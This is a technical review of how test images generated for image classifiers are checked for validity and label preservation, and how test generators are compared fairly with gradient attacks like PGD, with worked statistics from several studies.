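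Experts have to decide which features are irrelevant, and SeFaR has no way to check their judgement. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. Changing the type of vehicle would remove the bus, and the rule would no longer apply.

Some of their features are less clear-cut than vehicle colour. The requirement about the leftmost lane applies only outside intersections, and a traffic-light pole strongly suggests that an intersection is near. A network that responds to the pole may have learned something sensible about roads, even if its response breaks the requirement.

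## Checking that a generated test is valid and keeps its label

A failing image proves an error only if people can still recognise it and would still give it the seed's label. If people recognise 90 of 100 failing images and would give 45 of those the seed's label, the tester has shown 45 errors.

Because human labelling is slow, testers also use automatic checks. Some measure how far a test is from its seed, and others compare it with the training data.

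### Distance from the seed

The easiest check to run is a limit on how much the pixels may change. Gradient attacks already have one, the budget ε. Riccio and Tonella recommend adding one to pixel-based generators, because the tools they studied limit only the size of each change, if they set a limit at all, so small changes can add up to a large one. A pixel limit misses small changes that alter the meaning, such as the 20-pixel change that turned a "3" into a "5". It also rejects harmless changes, such as a new colour for a car.

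LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which the truncation experiments use to measure variety, compares two images by running them through a pretrained image network. It takes the differences between the network's internal values at several layers and weights them to match people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means more similar images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS to measure how closely attacked images resemble the originals. As a label check, LPIPS has much the same weakness as a pixel limit, because a small change to an image can change its correct label. For example, closing the loop of a 5 can turn it into a 6.

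A tester can also measure the distance between the features that a pretrained encoder extracts from the seed and from the test. The LATTE paper measures drift this way with DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled images. To use this distance as a check, a tester has to choose a cut-off and find out how often tests whose label has changed still fall below it.

The closest measurement of this comes from another encoder, OpenCLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, tested vision-language models instead of image classifiers, and dropped any altered picture whose similarity to its seed was below 0.90. In a sample of 3,000 altered pictures, this raised the share that kept the expected answer from 86.5% to 95.4%, at the cost of about 9% of the good ones. But more than a quarter of the pictures whose answer had changed still got through. (A vision-language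 model, not a person, decided which answers had changed.)

Duan and colleagues chose OpenCLIP because some of the models they tested were built on a different encoder, SigLIP. An encoder that is also part of the model under test could miss the same changes that the model misses.

Each of these distances needs a cut-off, and one that works on digits may fail on photographs. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, note that the values vary considerably between datasets. The tester therefore needs some human labels before they can use any of these checks.

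### Resemblance to the training data

A variational autoencoder (VAE) usually rebuilds images less accurately if they are unlike those it was trained on. Two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use this to detect invalid tests. Both use a VAE trained on the same images as the network under test, but they differ mainly in how they set the threshold for rejecting an image.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces DAIV (distribution-aware input validation). Its VAE outputs a range of likely values for each pixel, and DAIV scores an image by how well it fits those ranges. To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset of clearly invalid inputs, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the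 share of accepted images that are valid) and recall (the share of valid images that DAIV accepts).

For example, suppose there are 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothing. A threshold that accepts 95 digits and 5 pictures of clothing has 95% precision and 95% recall, so its F-measure is 0.95. A looser threshold that accepts all the digits and 25 pictures of clothing has 80% precision and 100% recall, so its F-measure is 0.89, and the tester would choose the stricter one. On real data, Dola and colleagues reached F-measures of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, the collection of house numbers.

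SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, needs no second dataset. It fits a Gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images. The tester picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that only that share of ordinary images should have larger errors. Riccio and Tonella set the rate at 0.01%, or one image in 10,000.

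Neither validator checks whether the label is still correct. If a "5" has become a clean "6", both should accept it because it looks like the training data. They can also misjudge validity. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and they avoided such datasets in their experiments.

### Asking 220 people

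In 2022, Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They ran five generators: the pixel-based DeepXplore and DLFuzz, the latent-space tools SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, and DeepJanus, which bends the strokes of digits. Each tool produced 100 failing images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. Each tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show pizza. DeepJanus was left out of the ImageNet test because it needs images it can describe as curves.

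The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and had two people look at each image. For the digit datasets, people chose one of the ten digits or said that the image didn't show one. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the network's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Each survey contained one obvious image, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. They also left out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

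The table gives their results. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it, which is the number of true errors per 100 failures. A true error is a valid image that kept the seed's label and that the network got wrong.

| Dataset | Generator | Images with agreement | Valid | Valid images that kept the label | True errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 81% | 92% | 75 |
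| | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100% | 99% | 99 |
| | SINVAD | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% | 58 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% | 53 |
| | DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 100% | 93% | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 77% | 79% | 61 |
| | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96% | 50% | 48 |
| | SINVAD | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% | 8 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% | 37 |
| | DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 61% | 9% | 5 |
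| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 90% | 94% | 85 |
| | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 95% | 95 |
| | SINVAD | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% | 50 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

On SVHN, 90% of SINVAD's images and 96% of DLFuzz's were valid, so a tester who checked only validity would have rated the two about equally. But only 9% of SINVAD's valid images were still fives, compared with 50% of DLFuzz's. That means about 8 in 100 SINVAD images were true errors (0.90 × 0.09), compared with 48 in 100 for DLFuzz (0.96 × 0.50). SINVAD's valid images were convincing house numbers, but they usually showed a different digit. Riccio and Tonella think this is because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training.

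The other low scores have different causes. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. DeepJanus redrew colour photographs of house numbers as black-and-white outlines, which people often couldn't read as the original digit.

The last column is a minimum. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network calls it a 7, the network is still wrong, but comparing its answer with the seed's label doesn't show this. The tester would have to compare the answer with the label people gave the new image.

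### How far to trust the table

The percentages leave out disputed images, which made up about a quarter of the SVHN tests. Of the 100 images from each tool, people confirmed about 35 true errors for DLFuzz and 6 for SINVAD. Counting every disputed image as a true error would raise these numbers to 62 and 32. DLFuzz would therefore still have more true errors, about 35 to 32, even if all of SINVAD's disputed images were true errors and none of DLFuzz's were.

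Studies are also hard to compare because they treat disputed images differently. In their comparison of generative models, Maryam and colleagues divided the number of valid images by all failures, including the disputed ones. Calculated this way, SINVAD's validity on SVHN falls from 90% to 67%.

Each dataset had only one seed class. A 5 can be turned into a 3, a 6 or an 8 with a few strokes, so other digits might keep their labels more or less often. The ImageNet results are even weaker evidence because each tool produced only 20 images, and SINVAD's percentages come from the 10 images on which people agreed.

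Half of DLFuzz's valid images on SVHN lost their label, which is also surprising because the tool only adds noise to real photographs. SVHN pictures are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may misread even unaltered ones. Having the same people label the unaltered seeds would show how much of the loss came from the noise.

### Dunn and colleagues' figure of 80%

Dunn and colleagues had people check tests generated by their tool, Feature Perturbations. About 80% of the tests kept the seed's label, which they considered high enough for the tests to reveal faults.

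In Riccio and Tonella's study, the same tool had a label preservation rate of 54% on MNIST, 46% on SVHN and 100% on ImageNet. Label preservation therefore depends on the dataset and the generative model as well as the tool. The study used the large BigGAN for ImageNet and a simpler GAN for the two digit datasets.

The perfect score comes from only 20 pictures of pizza, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because 20 out of 20 would happen about 1% of the time if the true rate were 80%. Pizza doesn't seem to be an easy class either, since only about half of the valid pizzas kept their label when Maryam and colleagues searched the same type of model with random changes. They also offered their assessors eight likely wrong classes, while Riccio and Tonella offered only the network's answer, which may have made "pizza" the natural choice. Testers who want to use the 80% figure should measure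 it again for their own model and classes.

### Why pixel changes pass so easily

DLFuzz's tests kept their label 99% of the time on MNIST and 95% on ImageNet. Each test starts as a labelled real image, and the added noise is usually too faint to change what people see. A gradient attack with a small perturbation budget has the same advantage. A latent-space generator redraws the whole image, which can itself change the label.

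But a high score doesn't mean that such inputs occur in use. The noise fools the network because a program has computed which way to change each pixel, and dust, poor light and cheap cameras don't change thousands of pixels in such a coordinated way.

These failures therefore matter more for security than for ordinary use. They are real errors, but the inputs that cause them may never occur in ordinary use. Checking that a test keeps its label doesn't show whether the change could happen in use, so the tester has to judge that separately.

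### How well the two validators matched people

In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV and SelfOracle matched human judgments of validity for 78% of the images on average. Riccio and Tonella describe this as a good match, but people accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted every image would have matched the human judgments about 88% of the time.

The counts behind the averages show the problem more clearly.

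| Dataset | Images people found invalid | DAIV rejected | SelfOracle rejected | Images people found valid | DAIV rejected | SelfOracle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
| SVHN | 70 | 40 | 29 | 296 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

On MNIST, people could read every image that either validator rejected. Real MNIST digits have completely black backgrounds, so a little grey noise raises the reconstruction error even when the digit is obvious. On ImageNet, the validators accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks from SINVAD. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost any texture, whether or not the whole picture makes sense.

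SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections on SVHN are weak evidence that it can recognize invalid images. All 29 were DeepJanus images, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of that tool's 76 images because of their black-and-white drawing style, although people found 46 of the 76 valid.

These results also cast doubt on an earlier finding by Dola and colleagues, who used a VAE to check tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, and found that 42% were invalid. People accept many images that such a VAE rejects. Their proposed remedy, which adds the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search objective, has the same problem. It produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST, but they used the same VAE to determine which tests were valid.

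### Validators that learn from human labels

Newer validators learn from human decisions directly. HiL-TV, the tool by Ghobari and colleagues, combines 13 image-comparison measures, some based on pixels and some on the features of pretrained networks. It works as follows:

1. People label a small share of the seed–test pairs as valid or invalid.
2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict those labels from the 13 measures.
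3. HiL-TV accepts the classifier's answer wherever its confidence is high enough.
4. People label a random batch of the remaining pairs.
5. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until no pairs remain.

HiL-TV was tested on photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea, to which an image-editing model had added rain, fog or snow. Experts checked that a cracked insulator was still cracked after the edit and that an intact one had not gained a defect, so "valid" here also covers label preservation. HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the 6,493 image pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%.

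On altered CIFAR-10 images, HiL-TV needed people to label 48.8% of the pairs to reach 96% accuracy, a figure that treats every human-labelled pair as correct. On the remaining pairs, HiL-TV was about 92% accurate, compared with about 81% for accepting every pair. The human labels are also less certain for these images, because the labellers saw each one for at most 200 milliseconds.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, fine-tuned an image network on the human validity labels from the 2022 study, with additional ImageNet tests. They compared it with six other validators on images outside its training data. DeepSVDD rejects images whose features lie too far from a central point. The last three validators are general vision-language models, which were given a description of a valid image but no examples. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people. The last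 row, calculated from the 2022 counts, gives the score for accepting every image.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Accepting every image | about 96% | about 81% | – |

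DeepNaqqal is the only validator that does better than accepting every test on both digit datasets, and its margin on MNIST is small. It predicts only validity, so a tester still has to check the label. Newer vision-language models than those in the table may do better.

### Vision-language models as judges

A judge can check more if it also has the seed. In *VLTest*, Duan and colleagues used the vision-language model Llama 4 Maverick as the judge and gave it the seed, the seed's known answer and the altered input. The judge first checked whether the known answer still applied, without access to the output of the model under test. In a separate call, it checked whether that output was wrong.

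The judge examined 148,314 apparent failures and confirmed 81.7% of them. It rejected 14.8% because the correct answer had changed, and most of the rest because the input made no sense or the judge could not decide. Nine graduate students then checked samples of the confirmed failures. Depending on the task and the type of failure, they agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the judge's confirmations. They also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked.

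These percentages are not directly comparable with DeepNaqqal's because the tasks differ and the main figure covers only confirmed failures. Still, the design addresses label preservation, which DAIV and SelfOracle do not.

The form of the question also affects how often a model's answers match people's. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses vision-language models as judges to answer specific questions about generated pictures. The judge agreed with people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that depended on visual evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on evidence in the picture.

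Adding a second judge may not help much. If two judges each independently disagreed with people on about 5% of yes-or-no questions, they would disagree with each other on about 9%. In *GenOlympiad*, each pair of judges disagreed on less than 4%, which suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes.

### A procedure for checking a set of failures

The following procedure uses people for the final measurement and works for any of the generators.

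1. Pass each seed through the generator without changing anything else, and drop it if people can't recognise the result or the network already gets it wrong. In *VLTest*, simply rebuilding a picture with the generative model changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of seeds.
2. Generate the tests, collect the failures and remove duplicates.
3. Draw a random sample of the failures, with at most one from each seed. Tests from the same seed tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different seeds.
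4. Mix in some unaltered seeds, to measure how often people misread ordinary images.
5. Have two people label each image independently, without showing them the seed, its label or the network's answer. The options should include likely wrong classes, "something else" and "cannot tell".
6. Ask a third person to settle disagreements. If no two people agree, don't count the image as a true error, but report how many such images there were.
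7. Record the share of sampled images that are valid, the share that kept the seed's label, and the share for which the network's answer differs from the label people gave.
8. Multiply the share of true errors by the total number of failures, and give a margin of error.

That margin depends on the sample size. The table shows the approximate 95% margins when about half the failures are true errors, which is when the margin is widest.

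| Failures labelled per generator | Margin for one generator | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

A sample of 100 is a reasonable minimum for each generator and dataset. It is enough to distinguish a true-error rate of 8% from one of 48%, but distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 400 from each generator. Twenty is too few. In *VLTest*, people agreed with 18 of 20 failures, but the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate ran from 68.3% to 98.8%.

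These simple formulas become unreliable near 0% and 100%. The tester can use an exact interval instead, as Duan and colleagues did. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses the majority vote of three experts to label each image, then estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. This means drawing 1,000 new samples from the labelled images, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the share for each sample.

An automatic judge can make the same number of human labels go further. Suppose a generator reports 2,000 failures, of which a judge accepts 1,500 and rejects 500. People label 100 from each group and find that 92% of the accepted failures and 10% of the rejected ones are true errors. The estimate is

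1,500 × 0.92 + 500 × 0.10 = 1,430 true errors

with a margin of about ±85. Labelling 200 failures drawn at random from all 2,000 would give a margin of about ±125. People have to label some of the rejected failures too, because otherwise the estimate would miss the 50 true errors that the judge threw away.

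## Comparing a test generator with gradient attacks fairly

Some testing researchers think test generators and gradient attacks should not be compared. In the LATTE paper, Duan and colleagues argue that the two have different objectives and success criteria. The goal of an attack is to succeed within a perturbation limit, while the goal of testing is to find unstable decisions, disagreements between networks and varied failures. They therefore compare LATTE only with other latent-space generators. Other testing researchers do include attacks in their comparisons. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), for example, uses FGSM and PGD as "peer techniques" in its experiment.

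### Does a gradient attack belong in the comparison?

The criteria differ less than Duan and colleagues suggest. Their single-network experiment starts from seeds that the network classifies correctly and counts a failure whenever the prediction changes. An untargeted attack succeeds under the same condition. A tester could also calculate the paper's other measures for PGD's images, including time, drift from the seed and the number of different wrong answers.

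Gradient attacks and test generators have different aims. An attacker needs only one bad input per seed, so PGD isn't designed to find varied failures. Running it from 10,000 random starts per seed would produce a huge number of failures on an ordinary network, but people could not tell most of them apart. PGD would therefore rank first by number of failures without being the more useful test.

The main reason to include an attack is to show how easily the network fails under a known budget. Suppose a generator breaks 60% of the seeds on each of two networks, meaning it finds at least one failure from each of those seeds. PGD with ε = 8/255 breaks 98% of the seeds on the first network and 40% on the second. The generator's result on the first network may only mean that the network is fragile. On the second, the generator must have broken at least a third of the seeds that PGD did not break.

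This argument also has limits. If an attack succeeds on nearly every seed for two fragile networks, the tester cannot tell which network is worse without lowering ε or reporting the smallest successful budget for each seed. PGD also tests only pixel changes within the budget, so a network that withstands it may still fail when the background changes.

A gradient attack is therefore worth including as a measurement of the network. It is a competing method only if someone claims that a generator finds more failures or produces better training data than attacks do.

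### The protocol

A fair comparison starts with the same network and the same seeds for every method, and the network must classify all of those seeds correctly. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the seeds. If the network already misclassifies 10% of one method's seeds, that method has a 10% failure rate before it changes anything. Some generators, such as Feature Perturbations, create their own seeds, but a tester can start PGD from those images too.

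Researchers should also state what access each method has. If PGD beats a black-box generator, its access to gradients may explain the whole lead. Adding Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, helps to separate the effect of access from that of the method. Access to data also matters, because a latent-space generator needs training on suitable images, while PGD needs only the seed.

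The comparison should also match computing effort, since a method may otherwise look better only because it made more attempts. PGD uses gradient passes, whereas a latent-space generator uses decodes (runs of the generative model) and queries (forward runs of the classifier). The earlier PGD example, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, needs 200 gradient passes per seed. The genetic search by Maryam and colleagues, with 25 images and up to 250 rounds, needs up to 6,250 decodes and as many queries. These counts can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, so the simplest solution is to allow each method the same time per seed on the same hardware and report the counts as well.

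A comparison should report training time separately, because the time it adds per seed depends on how many seeds the tester uses. Ten hours of training adds 360 seconds per seed for 100 seeds, but only 0.36 seconds for 100,000. The budget per seed also matters. Duan and colleagues note that when it is large, strong methods all break nearly every seed. Plotting the share of broken seeds against the time spent would show which method breaks them faster.

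All methods also need the same definition of failure, such as a wrong label or a disagreement between two networks. Scoring one method by wrong labels and another by disagreement would favour the first, because disagreement misses errors that the networks share. The tester should save every output as an ordinary image file and classify it again, since rounding the pixel values can undo a small perturbation.

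People should then check failures from both methods, mixed together, using the procedure in the previous section. Suppose a generator finds failures from 80 of 100 seeds and PGD from 70, and people still give the seed's label to 55% of the generator's failures and 98% of PGD's. The generator then has 44 true errors and PGD about 69. Without the check, the generator would have appeared to be ahead by ten. Checking only the generator's failures would also be unfair, because an attack with a large ε can change the correct label too. Newer image models do not necessarily produce more realistic tests. Fazlija and colleagues expected three diffusion-based attacks to do better than colour-based ones, but neither kind passed as unmodified.

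Finally, a fair comparison needs repeated runs of the whole experiment, ideally ten or more, and an effect size. Random starts and random mutations make results vary, so the result of a single run may be due to luck. One common effect size is the Vargha–Delaney statistic, Â₁₂, which is the chance that a random run of method A scores higher than a random run of method B, counting ties as half. If A breaks 80, 82 and 85 seeds in three runs and B breaks 78, 81 and 83, A is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so Â₁₂ is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher. A significance test can't replace an effect size, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough images.

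### Seeds broken and tests failed

Mzoughi and colleagues followed several of these steps when they compared four generators. Two of them, DeepHunter and SINVAD, appeared in earlier sections. DeepFault identifies neurons that are more active when the network fails, then changes pixels to activate them. AdvGAN trains a generator network to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 correctly classified seeds, divided into ten groups of 100.

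They measured failures in two ways:

- The defect detection rate is the share of seeds from which the tool produced at least one failing test.
- The attack success rate is the share of all generated tests that failed.

The table gives both, along with the average LPIPS distance from the seed (lower means more similar), the spread of the perturbation sizes and the time.

| Dataset | Tool | Seeds broken | Tests that failed | LPIPS | Spread | Seconds per image |
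|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
| | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
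| | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.3 | 743 |
| | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.1 | 60 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter broke 72% of the seeds although only 6% of its tests failed. This can happen when each seed is tested many times. If each test had an independent 6% chance of failing, about 21 tests per seed would break 72% of the seeds. The per-seed rate is useful for estimating how many inputs are at risk, but someone who has to run or inspect each test will care more about the per-test rate.

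The two rates are always equal for DeepFault and AdvGAN, as they would be with one test per seed. Comparing DeepHunter's 72% with AdvGAN's 84% may therefore mean comparing many attempts per seed with one. On CIFAR-10, 80.2% of SINVAD's tests failed, but only 52.3% of its seeds produced a failing test. That is impossible if every seed gets the same number of tests, so SINVAD probably generated more tests from the seeds that produced failures. Reporting the number of tests per seed would settle both questions.

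SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless. Its VAE could not handle the larger pictures and produced invalid images, some of them entirely black. The network still labelled them, and none of the labels matched the seed's, so every image counted as a success. The LPIPS distance of 0.94 was a warning sign. So was the average perturbation size, which the paper gives as infinite even though valid pixel values cannot produce an infinite change.

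Mzoughi and colleagues measure diversity by the standard deviation of perturbation sizes. A tool that only brightens images, but by very different amounts, would therefore get a high score, while one that rotates one image, blurs the next and adds rain to a third, always with the same total pixel change, would score zero. Duan and colleagues measure variety more directly by counting the different wrong answers per seed. For disagreements between two networks, they count the different pairs of conflicting answers, and they repeat the count on an equal number of failures from each tool so that a tool doesn't look more varied just because it found more failures.

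The times are also hard to use. SINVAD took 57.6 seconds per MNIST image here, whereas the LATTE paper gives 11.8 seconds for 10,000 tests, or about 0.001 seconds each. Duan and colleagues exclude training time. Mzoughi and colleagues include it, and they attribute most of SINVAD's time on the smaller datasets to training its VAE. They timed each tool on only ten seeds, so the training time was divided among ten images.

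The paper reports significant differences between the tools, with mostly large effects. But it describes a large effect as Â₁₂ above 0.5, which only shows which tool tended to score higher.

The comparison's most important omission is a standard gradient attack such as I-FGSM or PGD. DeepFault caused errors on 42.6% of the ImageNet seeds, the best result apart from SINVAD's, which was invalid, but we can't tell whether that is high without a standard attack to compare it with. It probably isn't, since Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, found that PGD caused errors on at least 96% of images for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

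### Metamorphic tests against PGD on street scenes

Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, did include gradient attacks. Their segmentation network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They score it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60/140, or 43%. The average IoU is called mIoU.

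The test generator SegRMT combines simulated camera faults such as missing regions, dead rows of pixels, random noise and lost colour channels. A person could name these changes, but they affect the camera's signal and not the scene, so SegRMT's tests are less semantic than those from a tool that changes the weather in an image.

A limit on PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, keeps the images recognisable. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

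PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value. The minimum of 20 decibels (dB) allows an MSE of 0.01, which is what moving every value by 0.1 would give. A genetic algorithm with 50 candidates and up to 100 generations then looks for the combination of faults with the highest score:

score = (1 − IoU) × PSNR/20

Any image with a PSNR below 20 dB scores zero. An image with an IoU of 0.10 and a PSNR of 24 dB scores 1.08, which is higher than the 0.95 scored by an image with an IoU of 0.05 and a PSNR of 20 dB.

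The table shows the results on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities. A lower mIoU means a more successful attack, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change.

| Method | mIoU | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.4% | – |
| FGSM | 11.3% | 20.6 dB |
| PGD, 10 steps | 9.4% | 21.8 dB |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8.5% | 21.8 dB |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.1% | 21.8 dB |
| C&W (the CW attack) | 21.7% | 21.3 dB |
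| SegRMT | 6.4% | 24.0 dB |

SegRMT did the most damage with the smallest average change, but the gradient attacks were poorly tuned. PGD used steps of 0.08 with a budget of 0.09, so a single step could use almost the whole budget for a pixel, and later steps could move it back and forth. That would explain why 100 steps did worse than 40. C&W was less effective than one-step FGSM, even with a larger limit of 0.15. The comparison also omits SegPGD, a version of PGD designed for segmentation, which the researchers cite. SegRMT beat the best PGD result by only 2.1 points, and better tuning might well eliminate that lead.

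The two sides also searched different sets of images. PGD could move each pixel value by at most 0.09, whereas SegRMT could turn a pixel completely black as long as the average change stayed small. A fairer baseline is easy to define, because the PSNR limit is an L2 budget in another form:

PSNR ≥ 20 dB is equivalent to ‖p‖₂ ≤ 0.1 · √n

where n is the number of pixel values. Every image that SegRMT may produce lies within this budget, so an L2 attack that found the worst change would lower mIoU at least as much. If L2 PGD still lost to SegRMT, the result would show that PGD searches badly on this network. It would not show that camera faults are more harmful than the worst pixel changes of the same size.

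The methods also used different amounts of computation. If each candidate needs one run of the network, SegRMT can use up to 5,000 forward passes per image, compared with 40 gradient passes for the strongest PGD attack. However, SegRMT does not need gradients.

The PSNR limit is a weak validity check. An image still has a PSNR of 20 dB after 1% of its pixels change from white to black. In these 2,048 by 1,024 pixel photographs, those pixels could form a square about 145 pixels wide, large enough to hide a pedestrian completely. If the network then fails to mark the pedestrian, it hasn't made a mistake, because the pedestrian is no longer visible.

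The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and report a Cohen's d of 0.64. This effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. They compared SegRMT with all five versions of the gradient attacks combined, which have an average mIoU of 12.0%. The weak C&W result raises that average considerably. Against 40-step PGD alone, d would be about 0.24 if the spread were the same.

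### Retraining on each method's images

The same study retrained the segmentation network on images from each method and tested every version on every set of altered images. Each column of the table is one retrained network, and each row is one set of test images. The figures are mIoU, so higher is better.

| Test images | Retrained on SegRMT | Retrained on C&W | Retrained on FGSM | Retrained on PGD, 10 steps | Retrained on PGD, 40 steps |
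|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.4% | 76.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| SegRMT | 53.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| C&W | 68.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 53.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.0% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 46.0% | 51.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

Training on SegRMT's images helped against gradient attacks, raising mIoU on the 40-step PGD images from 8.5% to 46%. Training on gradient attacks hardly helped against SegRMT, and the two networks trained on PGD images scored below the original network's 6.4%. In the paper's table, the network retrained on SegRMT images did worst of the retrained networks on all four sets of gradient-attack images, although the paper states that it did best on all datasets.

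The test images appear to have been fixed sets, with no new attack run on each retrained network. If so, the 66% on PGD images measures performance against perturbations computed for an earlier version of the network, and a new PGD attack would probably lower the figure sharply. The same applies to SegRMT's 53.8%. A fair retraining test would rerun every method on every retrained network.

### Diffusion models against PGD

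NatADiff, the generator by Collins and colleagues, uses Stable Diffusion to create new pictures that contain hints of a wrong class. At each denoising step, it combines a prompt for the correct class with a prompt for both classes, such as "banana and burger". It also follows the classifier's gradient, averaged over several transformed copies of the image so that fine pixel patterns largely cancel out. If the classifier doesn't give the finished picture the chosen wrong label, the program tries again with stronger guidance.

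The table compares the untargeted version with PGD and AutoAttack. In each cell, the first figure is the error rate on the network that supplied the gradients. The second is the average error rate over eight other networks, calculated from the individual results.

| Network attacked | PGD | AutoAttack | NatADiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% / 7.3% | 100% / 8.2% | 99.3% / 64.3% |
| Inception v3 | 99.7% / 6.6% | 100% / 7.5% | 99.4% / 63.4% |
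| ViT-H | 96.2% / 6.4% | 100% / 6.7% | 99.6% / 66.0% |

All three methods almost always fooled the network they attacked, so the more interesting comparison is how often their images also fooled other networks. PGD's images hardly transferred. When PGD attacked ResNet-50, the other networks misclassified 7.3% of the resulting images, compared with 5.7% of the unaltered photographs.

NatADiff's figures need a different baseline because it does not start from those photographs. Stable Diffusion's pictures may be hard to classify even without an attack. Another generator in the study only follows the classifier's gradient during denoising, which according to Collins and colleagues changes the picture very little. Yet the other networks misclassified about 31% of its pictures in the targeted ResNet-50 test. Perturbations this small rarely transfer to other networks, so much of that 31% may be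 ordinary error on generated pictures, and the same error would be part of NatADiff's 64%. Running the diffusion model without any guidance on the same classes would measure this error.

Like I-FGSM, PGD is a weak baseline for transfer. The study also includes a stronger one, ACA, which uses a diffusion model to alter existing photographs. The images ACA made to attack ResNet-50 fooled the other eight networks 49.6% of the time on average. NatADiff's lead over ACA is therefore about 15 percentage points, compared with 57 over PGD.

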